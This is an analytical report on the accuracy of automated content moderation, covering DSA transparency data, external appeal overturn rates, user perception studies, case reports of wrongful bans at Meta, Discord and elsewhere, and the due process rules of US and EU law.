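The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes platforms publish two kinds of record. Transparency reports give totals and indicators of the automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break down accuracy by language. The Transparency Database contains a public statement of reasons for each decision, recording what the platform did and on what grounds. According to the European Commission, 99% of the decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than responding to reports of illegal content.

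Since July 2025, platforms have had to write these reports to a common template, which includes accuracy, precision and recall and a description of how the platform calculated them. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks the first reports written to this template against the database, to which eight social media platforms had submitted 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. The statements don't contain the posts and can't be linked to them, so researchers can count removals but can't judge whether any of them were right.

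Outsiders therefore depend on the accuracy indicators to judge errors, and Agarwal and colleagues identify three ways to produce them. A platform can recheck a sample of its decisions, as Meta does for its precision figures. It can describe its accuracy in words. Or it can count every decision that nobody successfully challenged as correct, which takes almost no effort. With the last method, a platform can raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals. The first site in the earlier example reversed 8,000 of its million deletions, so it could report 99.2% accuracy even though a tenth of the deletions were wrong.

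TikTok (2025) coincidentally reported the same figure, 99.2%, as the accuracy rate of its moderation systems in the first half of 2025, but the match doesn't show that TikTok calculated its rate from appeals. For the second half of the year, according to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The change in wording suggests that the two numbers measure different things, rather than that the error rate tripled in six months, from 0.8% to 2.4%.

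| Platform | Period | Published figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | First half of 2026 | About 91% | Correct share of enforcement actions worldwide, from a labelled sample |
| Instagram | First half of 2026 | About 92% | The same |
| TikTok | First half of 2025 | 99.2% | "Accuracy rate" of moderation systems, in its EU report |
| TikTok | Second half of 2025 | 97.6% | Automated decisions "confirmed as correct" |

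TikTok and Meta differ in their rules, in the mix of content they remove and probably in what they count as an error, so this table does not show that TikTok errs less than Meta.

Even a small error rate produces many mistakes at this volume. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. If 2.4% of the automated removals were wrong, as in the previous six months, about 2.3 million uploads were removed by mistake. TikTok had reported 27.8 million removals a year earlier, but the new template took effect in between, so some of the increase may reflect a change in counting. Over a slightly longer period, TikTok cut its human moderators for the region from 6,354 to 3,738.

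Platforms' transparency reports also contradict their entries in the database, as several studies have documented. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes how Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, while their database entries included no fully automated decisions. X, formerly Twitter, had the same discrepancy. That database therefore could not have been a starting point for comparing the errors of software with those of people.

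Trujillo and colleagues found that problems remained under the new template. X submitted almost nothing to the database for the first 56 days of the period, and the median delay between its decisions and the corresponding statements was 30.9 days. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days. User counts, which researchers need to calculate errors per person, can also be implausible. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Some reports also mix services. Meta warns in its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) that Facebook-only data was not always available.

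### Overturn rates outside the platforms

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA. In the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission.

The most detailed figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). The centre checks whether a decision followed the platform's own policies. It made about 10,300 decisions but saw the disputed content in only 2,907 cases. It overturned the platform's decision in 59% of those. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform supplied no content and the centre decided for the user by default.

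Counting the defaults would raise the overturn rate to 88%, which is presumably why MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) gives a figure of more than three-quarters for the centre's first report. A default shows only that the platform didn't cooperate, so it isn't evidence that the original decision was wrong.

The table covers only cases in which the centre saw the content.

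| Disputed decision | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| All removals | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Removals for hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Removals for harassment or bullying | 40 | 43% |
| All content left up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Reported hate speech left up | 1,433 | 70% |
| Reported harassment or bullying left up | 79 | 37% |
| Account suspensions | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Different people bring disputes about hate speech left up and hate speech removed, which may partly explain why platforms seem to err more often when they leave it up. Three civil society organisations submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes about content left up, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. These organisations had reason to pick clear violations, whereas a person disputing the removal of their own post doesn't have thousands of examples to choose from.

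The platforms also influence which suspension cases the centre can review. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The 35% would understate how often suspensions in general are wrong if Meta could find the content more easily when the violation was well documented, and overstate it if the missing cases were mostly obvious spammers.

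The centre's decisions are more useful as findings about individual cases than for calculating rates. It concluded that 306 removals on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok were wrong under the platforms' own rules. Agarwal and colleagues treat such cases as decisions that a platform should have reversed but upheld, so the number of internal reversals understates the known mistakes. The effect on the platforms' totals is tiny, because the centre handles thousands of disputes while users appeal tens of millions of decisions internally each year. Users who win may still get no remedy, because the centre's decisions aren't binding. The decisions take 65 days on average, and the centre seldom learns whether a platform has carried them out.

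### Actions that leave almost no record

When a platform hides comments without telling their authors, nobody appeals and no decisions are reversed, so outsiders can't prove any mistakes from reversals, even if half the hidden comments were harmless. Silent hiding could therefore make a platform's appeal statistics look better than deletion would, even if the classifier and its errors were the same.

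The DSA gives users in the EU a way to challenge hidden posts, but records of such disputes are only beginning to accumulate. Appeals Centre Europe started to accept disputes about demoted content and warning screens in March 2026, the last month of its report. It also says that YouTube considers comments outside the DSA's scope, which would exclude much of the material that toxicity models score. Meta's precision figures may not cover hidden comments either, because Meta says it samples "actioned" content but explains the measure in terms of removals.

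Other mistakes are missing from the statistics because of how platforms classify them. Meta may send no notice when it removes something as spam or phishing, so a person whose harmless comment is mistaken for spam may not know it was removed. A comment that expires in a moderation queue may never be counted as a removal. When a mistaken prompt persuades someone to abandon a draft, there is no published post to restore or decision to contest.

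Platforms could measure most of these errors without waiting for complaints. Facebook keeps a record of which comments it hides, since its researchers used those records to study the effect of hiding. Reviewers could label a random sample of hidden comments just as they label removals. A newspaper could do the same on a small scale. If an editor read 200 randomly chosen hidden comments and found 40 of them acceptable, the newspaper could estimate its filter's precision at about 80%, give or take six percentage points.

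## Surveys and interviews: how users and moderators see automated decisions

Platforms record how many decisions are reversed, but not what users think of the software and people that make them. Those opinions have practical consequences. Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, cite research in which people who considered moderation fair went on to break fewer rules. But opinions are a poor measure of accuracy, because people can accept wrong decisions and resent correct ones.

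### Human, algorithm or jury

Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 American Facebook users four moderation decisions each. The decisions were about real posts, most of them chosen because people disagreed about whether Facebook should remove them. They supposedly came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of Facebook users, but the outcomes were random. Participants rated each process on five questions, including how trustworthy and how impartial it was, and the researchers added the answers into a score with a range of 20 points.

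The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury. The other differences between the processes were too small to distinguish from chance. Participants' own views of the post mattered far more. Those who fully agreed with an outcome rated the process about 7.4 points higher than those who fully disagreed, whoever had supposedly made the decision. Some judged a process's trustworthiness by the decisions they had just seen, although these were random.

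When participants compared the four directly, 51% called the algorithm the most impartial, but 34% called it the least trustworthy, about as many as chose the contractor. Half of those who trusted it least said it lacked human understanding.

Gonçalves and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with representative samples totalling 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Participants judged the deletion of someone else's comment, which contained either profanity or hate speech, and were told whether a human or an algorithm had deleted it. They rated the algorithm as more transparent than the human, especially when nobody explained the deletion. The researchers had expected the opposite. People learn equally little from an unexplained deletion whoever made it, so perhaps they assume that software applies a fixed rule.

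In other studies, users viewed human moderators more favourably than AI. Barr's *Tackling misleading incivility online* reports that a representative sample of 572 Austrian internet users trusted human moderators more than AI. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* describes an experiment in which nearly 400 people tried what they believed was a new social network. They saw clear or ambiguous harassment, and the site attributed its moderation to AI, to other users or to nobody in particular. According to Hartmann and colleagues' summary, users are more likely to question the fairness and accountability of AI moderators when the content is unclear.

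These findings conflict less than they seem to, because transparency, impartiality and trust are different things. People appear to think software is consistent but doubt its judgement in hard cases. If so, they may be fairly comfortable with software deciding the clear cases and sending the doubtful ones to a person.

### Explanations and appeals

Platforms don't always explain adequately why they removed a post. According to research cited in *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), this affects how users see the moderation process.

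A poor explanation may be worse than none. Gonçalves and colleagues gave some participants no reason for a comment's deletion, some a specific reason and some a link to the community guidelines. The link made the deletion seem less fair and reduced trust in the moderator. Someone who follows the link has to guess which of many rules the comment broke.

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment that compared several ways of appealing a moderation decision with having no appeal. None of them improved people's ratings of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their sense of control. The appeals that participants wrote help to explain why. People contested the decision itself, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency, which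 reversing a single decision doesn't address.

Appeals are useful even if they do not change users' opinions of the platform, because a successful appeal restores a wrongly removed post.

*AppealMod* (2023) cites research in which users ranked communication, especially with human moderators, among the three best ways to improve their ability to contest decisions. Reading every appeal takes moderators a lot of time, so the paper proposes a system that asks banned users to put in some effort before moderators review their appeals. Its designers suggest that this could make users feel heard, but acknowledge that extra hurdles can also make a process seem less fair. They left the question of how users perceive the system to later research.

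### Who reports removals, and of what

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 American adults from an online panel whether they had lost content or accounts in the past year, counting only removals that the person disagreed with. They found that 29% had lost content and 12% had lost an account. The researchers deliberately recruited many members of minorities, so these percentages don't represent the American public.

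| Groups compared | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender and cisgender | 46% and 26% | 19% and 10% |
| Conservative and moderate | 34% and 25% | 21% and 10% |
| Black and white | No significant difference | 16% and 10% |

A second survey asked what the platforms had removed and why. Haimson and colleagues analysed the answers of 207 people who were conservative, transgender or Black (some belonged to more than one group). Among the 70 conservatives, 14 described posts that the researchers classified as clear misinformation, compared with 2 of the 66 transgender participants and 3 of the 100 Black participants. Conservatives also lost more posts about Covid-19 and more posts that they or the platform considered offensive. One had called someone an idiot on Quora. Another had written on Facebook that he hated LGBT people, and denied that this was hate speech.

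Transgender participants more often had posts removed as adult content even though the posts seemed to follow the rules (14 of 66). One had posted a selfie on Tumblr with their chest taped and covered, which the site's rules allowed. Another 10 had lost posts that criticised or insulted a dominant group, such as men. Eleven of the 100 Black participants had lost posts about racism or racial justice, compared with 1 of the 70 conservatives.

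Haimson and colleagues conclude that platforms were mostly enforcing their rules when they removed conservatives' posts, whereas many of the posts transgender and Black users lost were permitted or fell into a grey area. The differences in subject matter are large enough to take seriously, and the removals of posts about racism fit the higher error rates that researchers have measured for African American English. But the researchers compared the platforms' rules with participants' descriptions of their posts, which may be favourable, and not with the posts themselves. They also disclose that they are all politically liberal, which matters when judging what counts as offensive.

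The wording of the survey question also excluded removals that people accepted, so a group that objects more readily would seem to lose more posts even if platforms treated everyone alike. The team recruited more conservatives after an early analysis suggested a disparity, which makes a chance difference more likely to look significant.

The survey is weak evidence about toxicity scores in particular. Many of the removals concerned nudity or misinformation, which toxicity models don't measure, and participants could rarely have known whether software was involved. *(In)visible moderation* (Thach, Mayworm and colleagues, 2022), a later study of marginalised users on Twitch and Reddit, notes that bias is hard to assess because the processes behind removals are largely invisible. Silent hiding is even harder to study, because people can't report what they don't know about. If a platform hid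 one group's comments more often than another's, a survey like this one would probably miss the difference.

### Which comments people would remove

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compares how users, software and professional moderators judged the same comments. OpenWeb, which runs the comment sections on the news portal AOL, asked 863 registered users whether to keep or remove ten real comments, two each for violence, personal attacks, hate speech, sexual content and the exposure of private information. OpenWeb's system, which uses Perspective among other signals, had already sorted the comments, and a professional moderator had made a final decision on each.

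Users chose to leave comments up 66% of the time. Of the ten comments, the software had published seven pending review and held three for approval, while the professionals had approved five. Users agreed with the software in 65% of their decisions and with the professionals in 54%.

A system that published all ten comments would have matched users' judgments 66% of the time, slightly more often than OpenWeb's software did, so the software's result doesn't show that it reflected users' standards particularly well. Its decision was also easier, because a moderator would check whatever it published.

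In 38% of their decisions to leave a comment up, users said it wasn't toxic. In another 35%, they accepted that it was uncivil but thought removal went too far. A user can therefore agree with a model's high score and still object to the platform's response. The software held one personal attack and a professional blocked it, but 56% of users would have left it up.

Ten comments are too few to show how people judge a whole category, and users saw them without the surrounding conversation. OpenWeb designed and ran the survey with input from Barnoy. The participants were unpaid volunteers, so they may care more about moderation than most readers do.

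Other surveys suggest that no single policy would satisfy everyone. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed people in ten countries a hateful post and found that their preferred response depended on their ideology and on how much they valued free speech. The Austrians in Barr's survey generally wanted moderators to delete insults, but for misinformation they preferred a reply or another interactive response. Their political identity and attitudes to censorship also influenced these preferences.

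### A toxicity detector in the keyboard

Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people to design a phone keyboard that would respond to toxic messages as someone typed them. Such a keyboard could work in private messaging apps like WhatsApp, where platforms can't easily moderate. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* describes the four workshops they held, one each for interface researchers, experts on online abuse, moderators, and people who had sent toxic messages they later regretted.

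Participants doubted that the keyboard could assess a message without information about the relationship between sender and recipient. One expert pointed out that calling a friend a "bitch" may cause no offence, while the same word would hurt a stranger. The keyboard could also miss a campaign in which hundreds of people each send one mild message to the same person.

They expected the keyboard to work best on people who didn't realise their words were hurtful, and perhaps on those who were briefly angry. They thought it would do little to stop people who abuse others for fun, to impress an audience or as part of an organised campaign. Such people might use a high score to confirm that a message would hurt, or compete for the highest one.

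These workshops can identify possible problems, but not how common they would be, because the keyboard was hypothetical. In Twitter's trial of prompts, users who revised a reply rarely made it more offensive, which is somewhat reassuring. But Twitter's prompt didn't give users a score to compete over.

### What moderators want from a forecast

In *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022), Schluger, Chang and colleagues interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators for about an hour each. The administrators also tried a prototype that used CRAFT, the forecasting model in ConvoWizard, to rank live discussions by their risk of turning abusive.

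Wikipedia administrators already try to calm discussions that seem to be heading for trouble, by steering them back to the topic or reminding people of the rules. They can't impose a sanction before someone has committed an offence. One administrator had largely stopped giving even gentle reminders because editors assume that an administrator who turns up is preparing to punish them. A false alarm can therefore do harm even if the moderator only posts a friendly comment.

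Four of the nine were confident that they could foresee hostility anywhere on Wikipedia. Another four thought they could foresee it only in particular contexts, and with low confidence. The last thought they could do so only on a few topics among people they knew. Their main difficulty was keeping track of so many discussions. Five said that the prototype's scores, or the arrows showing whether tension was rising, would help them find which discussions to watch.

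The administrators mostly felt the scores matched their own impressions, though they disagreed with some high scores because they expected the angry editor to leave instead of replying. Their agreement makes them more likely to use the tool, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are right, and CRAFT later raised many false alarms on Change My View. The administrators may be more receptive than moderators elsewhere, since Wikipedia has used automated tools for years and the researchers recruited participants through other participants' recommendations.

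One administrator said they would trust a tool that highlighted a heated discussion, but would be less inclined to trust one that recommended blocking someone. Part of the difficulty is deciding who is to blame. Administrators described editors who stay polite while wearing down everyone who disagrees with them, until somebody loses their temper. A model that scores only the language would flag the person who lost their temper and miss the editor who provoked them.

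Several administrators wanted the tool to identify the comment that would set off a quarrel, and five wanted information about the participants, such as their usernames, experience or past activity. Schluger and colleagues warn against using current models to assign blame or to profile people by their past behaviour. Some of this information may also be less useful than administrators expect. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a model that used only editors' experience and anonymity did barely better than chance.

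## Case reports: wrongful restrictions and bans

News reports can follow one user's case from the event that triggered the sanction through the notice and appeal to the outcome. A well-documented case proves that a failure is possible and shows how it happens. Reporters hear mainly from people who complain, and they write about the most striking cases, so their reports can't show how common the failure is.

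Most of the recent cases involve Meta, which spent 2026 replacing human reviewers with language models. Several of the mistaken bans came from older software or security systems rather than the new models.

### Meta's move to language models

On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models. In the announcement, Meta (2026) promised to switch only once the new systems consistently outperformed its current methods, and said that people would keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), dated the same day, says more definitely that people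 make the final decision on those appeals.

By June, language models had taken over about half of all review requests, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. The Financial Times reported these figures, which Wallace (2026) summarises in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. The newspaper's sources said the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's large investments in AI, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta denies this and points to quality, saying that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10% more violations.

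The 13% figure isn't broken down into false positives and false negatives, or by type of violation, such as hate speech or scams. It also compares error rates, so the number of mistakes could still rise if the models make more decisions than human reviewers did. If reviewers get 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the models get 87 wrong, but the models are cheaper, and if Meta used them to make 15% more decisions, they would make 100 mistakes too. The early results in Meta's announcement cover scams, impersonation, hijacked accounts and sexual solicitation, but not hate speech or harassment.

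Some employees object that Meta is moving too fast. heise reports complaints that the models block or hide harmless posts and that Meta does not measure their performance adequately. Meta rejects the criticism. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* attributes the complaint about harmless posts to a single insider, so that complaint is weak evidence of how often this happens. It is also compatible with Meta's figures, since a model can make fewer errors than people and still hide many harmless posts.

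Meta trained the models partly on its human reviewers' past decisions. A model trained this way can learn the reviewers' habitual mistakes, so a second model trained on the same decisions would be a poor way to review appeals against the first.

### What triggered the sanctions

Most of the following cases began with systems for detecting fraud, automated traffic or child abuse material, and none is known to have begun with a toxicity score.

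| Account | Apparent trigger | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram | Rule against fraud and deception | Permanent ban |
| JuneteenthNY on Meta's platforms | Alleged child exploitation material, after hackers seized the accounts | Permanent ban |
| No Kings on Instagram | Rapid automated reading of posts | About 90 minutes offline |
| President Lula's accounts on Meta's platforms | Unclear; Meta blames technical errors | Restricted sharing and reach |
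| About 8,400 Discord accounts | Images that resembled known illegal material | Ban |
| A Minnesota radio executive on Facebook | News posts taken for child exploitation | Permanent ban |

### The business accounts

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. One night in March 2026, Meta told her it had marked the accounts for deletion for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. It never identified the post at issue, as Notebookcheck's *Instagram* (2026) points out. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal with the words "You cannot request another review of this decision."

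The New York Times reported several wrongful bans in July, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times stepped in. In another case, Meta restored an influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, and then restored it again.

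Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, replied that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts that the Times asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence for or against the new language models. His reply covers only the bans, not the appeals. Constantin describes the rejection of Hanson's appeal as automated, which would contradict Meta's statement that people make the final decision. The published parts of the rejection don't show whether a person or software decided.

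Human review doesn't guarantee a correct result. Slashdot summarises BBC reporting from 2025 about a man who spent a month appealing against an Instagram ban. A human moderator apparently checked the case in June and decided that he had broken a rule. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, he lost his Instagram account again and, for the first time, his Facebook account. As with the influencer, winning an appeal did not protect him from another ban. If Meta reverses a decision without fixing its cause, the same person may trigger the same system again.

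Some reports give only the user's side. In *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026), Jasmine Ault of Toronto says that Meta permanently closed her accounts without warning, that she lost 20 years of memories, and that she has been able to reach only AI chatbots. Her testimony is good evidence of how hard it can be to reach a person at Meta, but weaker evidence that the ban was wrong, because nobody independent has compared her posts with the rules.

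### The No Kings suspension

No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, held its fourth national day of action, focused on early voting, on 17 October 2026. Its Instagram account went offline at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, while events were under way across the country. The account reappeared after about 90 minutes, but the organisers couldn't post until after 5 p.m., according to Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*.

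Just after 6 p.m., Meta's vice-president of communications, Andy Stone, apologised and called the suspension an error. He said that very frequent posting, sharing or commenting can trigger automated systems, and that this had happened here. No Kings replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours.

The next day, Stone gave a different explanation. He said Meta's network security systems had detected a tool that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the earlier volume. *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026) quotes him as saying that the requests looked like bot traffic rather than a person browsing.

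The second explanation fits the facts better, because a tool that only reads would leave no trace in the coalition's posting history. But outsiders can't check it because the evidence is in Meta's own logs. People also had some reason to doubt Sunday's explanation, since it replaced a confident one from Saturday. Legum asked Meta whether the Trump administration had contacted it about No Kings, but Meta did not answer that question.

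Legum lists other mistaken restrictions that affected Trump's critics, including the suspension in September of Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by his son-in-law. A list like this can raise a suspicion of bias, but confirming it would require knowing how often Meta mistakenly restricts similar accounts that support Trump.

If Stone's second explanation is right, the detector correctly identified software reading Instagram at high speed, and Meta's error was to suspend the account. It could presumably have slowed or blocked the tool's requests and left the account visible to the public. The timing was probably not a coincidence, because a protest group has most reason to search hashtags and read posts during its protest. A system that reacts to sudden activity is therefore likely to make mistakes on the days when a suspension does the most damage.

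### Lula's accounts and the Brazilian courts

On 10 October 2026, two weeks before a presidential runoff, the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. In this petition and later filings, described by Wallace, the campaign alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also cited comments calling Bolsonaro a "futuro presidiário" (future prisoner), which Meta's automatic translation had turned into "future president". Folha de S. Paulo, a newspaper, then reported that Meta employees had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's.

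On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally, with a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) for each day it failed to comply. The court found Meta's first response insufficient, and on 19 October gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate. Meta denied any unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. It listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

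Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that Meta still hadn't fully complied, partly because it hadn't explained how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. Federal prosecutors filed a separate civil suit on 21 October. Lula won the runoff four days later with 51.8% of the valid votes. In early November, the electoral court had still not decided whether to fine Meta.

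The main dispute is whether the errors undermine Meta's explanation. The prosecutor's office argued that they do, because they differed between the candidates. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a technical fault can easily affect one side more. For instance, a classifier that misreads a phrase will mostly restrict the campaign that uses it. This would be unequal treatment without intent to favour a candidate, and the order to treat the two equally would still apply.

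Lula's campaign had the staff to notice that his posts were spreading less than expected and the standing to get a court order within five days, whereas Hanson waited a week for a rejection. Most people whose posts a platform quietly restricts have neither the staff nor the standing.

### The Discord fault

In July 2026 Discord, a chat service popular with people who play video games, admitted that it had banned thousands of people for sharing harmless images, many of which contained grids. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, mentions chessboards and inventories from the game Minecraft. One user said Discord had permanently suspended him for child sexual abuse material after he posted a Minecraft screenshot.

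According to Discord's statement, quoted by the news site GMX, its software compares each image with known harmful material. Because such matching can produce false positives, a member of the safety team is supposed to review every match before Discord takes any further action, and the user can't upload anything in the meantime. A bug made the system ban the account instead of only blocking uploads. The bug also stopped the ban from being lifted automatically, so people stayed banned even after a reviewer had cleared them.

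The human reviewers in this case did their job, but it made no difference to the users. A platform could truthfully report that people check every match while thousands of innocent users remain locked out. To know whether review protects users, one has to check whether a reviewer's decision changes the account's status.

A bug banned about 8,200 Discord users between May and the beginning of July, and another 200 over the following weekend. Discord has reinstated all of them. Even if the bug began on the first of May, it caused well over 100 bans a day on average, so the rate that last weekend was not unusual, but the problem was now getting publicity. According to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, the controversy began when one user described the problem on X. Thousands of earlier bans had apparently not alerted the company.

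### News posts taken for abuse

Joel Glaser's case most resembles a toxicity model's typical mistake. Glaser heads an association of public radio stations in Minnesota. FOX 9's *Facebook bans Minnesota radio exec after AI flags news posts* reports that Facebook permanently disabled his account after its AI flagged news posts as child exploitation. The flagged posts included an alert about a missing child and a story about a Holocaust survivor.

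Both posts were about harm to people, and neither encouraged it. Hate speech classifiers make a similar mistake when they flag someone who quotes an insult to condemn it. The comparison is limited because a child safety system may react to a photograph as well as to the words, and FOX 9's report doesn't establish which feature of the posts triggered it.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

Discord is the only company here that published a count. It has more than 200 million monthly users, so the fault affected roughly one in 24,000 of them. The share of bans that were wrong could still be high if Discord correctly banned few people for the same offence over the same period.

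The evidence on Meta is only indirect. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking it to explain its bans and let humans review appeals, but a signature doesn't show that the signer lost an account, let alone wrongly. According to 凤凰网's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, the group that started the petition also offers account recovery services, so it has an interest in the issue. Meta's published precision figures imply far more mistakes than reporters could follow up, but they cover removed content, not closed accounts.

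The share of reported bans that end in reinstatement probably overstates the chances of people whose bans go unreported. Many of the account holders in the reports had large audiences, and some got their accounts back only after a journalist contacted Meta, which is less likely to happen for someone with 200 followers. Reporters can also be surest that a ban was wrong when the company admits it, so the reports favour cases that the company has already put right.

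### From fraud filters to toxicity scores

These cases are relevant to toxicity scores mainly because they show what can happen after a system flags someone. A platform that bans users automatically, doesn't identify the offending post and lets software answer appeals can treat a person accused of hateful conduct the same way as one accused of fraud. The lack of explanation extends beyond fraud cases, and the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's decisions, has raised due process concerns about how the company disables accounts in general.

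A system that matches images against a database fails for different reasons than a model that classifies comments, so the errors of one don't show how accurate the other is. Platforms may also reasonably set a much lower threshold for child abuse material than for insults, and will then get more false positives for each violation they catch.

Platforms can ban someone immediately over an alleged link to child exploitation, but they normally ban users for abusive comments only after repeated strikes. A person wrongly flagged for toxicity therefore has more chances to object, provided that the platform tells them about each strike.

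Human review, however, may correct fewer mistakes about toxicity. Anyone looking at a Minecraft inventory can see that it isn't child abuse, but a reviewer reading a sarcastic reply or a reclaimed slur may not know who is speaking to whom, and may make the same mistake as the model.

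## Due process: rules, rulings and arguments

People who lose an account by mistake want much the same things from a platform as from a court: notice, reasons, a chance to answer, an impartial review and a proportionate penalty. Whether they have a right to any of this depends mainly on where they live.

### Private companies and the American Constitution

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments guarantee due process, but only against the federal government and the states. Meta is a private company, so it can close an account without a hearing and without violating either amendment. The First Amendment's protection of free speech has the same limit, although many Americans are unaware of it, as Klonick (2023) notes in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*. Platforms can therefore remove legal speech that the government would have to tolerate, as Techdirt (2020) explains. Users might have a constitutional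 claim if officials forced a company to ban them, but they would first need to find out that this happened.

Most American users depend instead on their contract with the platform, the terms of service. A platform that ignores its own terms may be in breach, but the company writes those terms and usually gives itself wide discretion to suspend people. American law also shields platforms from many lawsuits over what they remove.

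Voluntary standards fill part of the gap. Human rights organisations and advocates issued the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 and revised them in 2021. Under the first principle, companies should use automation to identify or remove posts, or to suspend accounts, only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes" (quoted in York and McSherry, 2026, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*).

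The principle sets no numerical threshold for confidence, although deleting a post calls for much more confidence than choosing what reviewers read first. Some systems would fail to meet the principle however it was interpreted. York and McSherry cite leaked documents showing that Meta's tools for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. If that means 77% of the deletions were wrong, precision was 23%.

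Human rights law has a more developed test. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction on speech must be set out in a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The treaty binds states, but under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect the same rights. According to SMEX, Meta has endorsed both the Guiding Principles and the Santa Clara Principles. An endorsement alone gives a banned user little basis for a lawsuit. Douek adds that the case law concerns restrictions by governments and offers little guidance on how to judge those imposed by private companies.

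### One user under the Digital Services Act

The EU has turned several of these expectations into law. Suppose Ana, who lives in Lisbon, posts on a large social network, quoting an insult about immigrants in order to criticise it. A model gives her post a toxicity score of 0.93, and the network hides it from other people. After two more posts like it, the network suspends her for a week.

A user's first protection applies before she writes anything. In the adopted text of the DSA, published by the Council of the EU, Article 14 requires platforms to describe their moderation in their terms, including any algorithmic decision-making and human review, in language that users can understand. Platforms must also apply their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to freedom of expression. The article doesn't mention thresholds or error rates. It requires platforms to notify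 users of significant changes to the terms, but a platform can change which posts it hides by retraining its model, without changing its terms.

When the network hides Ana's post, Article 17 entitles her to a statement of reasons by the day the restriction begins. The network must tell her what it did, which rule it relied on, why the post broke that rule, how she can contest the decision, and whether software detected the post or helped decide the outcome. Hiding individual posts without telling their authors is therefore generally unlawful in the EU. According to *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024), the network can generate the statement automatically. Article 17 does not expressly entitle Ana to see the score.

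Article 17 does not cover several common actions. Husovec argues that a warning label is probably not covered unless the platform also restricts the post, though Facebook seems to treat some labels as restrictions. A prompt shown before publication is not covered because it does not restrict the post. If the network had changed its ranking system to show less violent content overall, it would have to make a general public disclosure but would not have to give Ana an individual explanation. Platforms also do not have to provide a statement of reasons when they restrict deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

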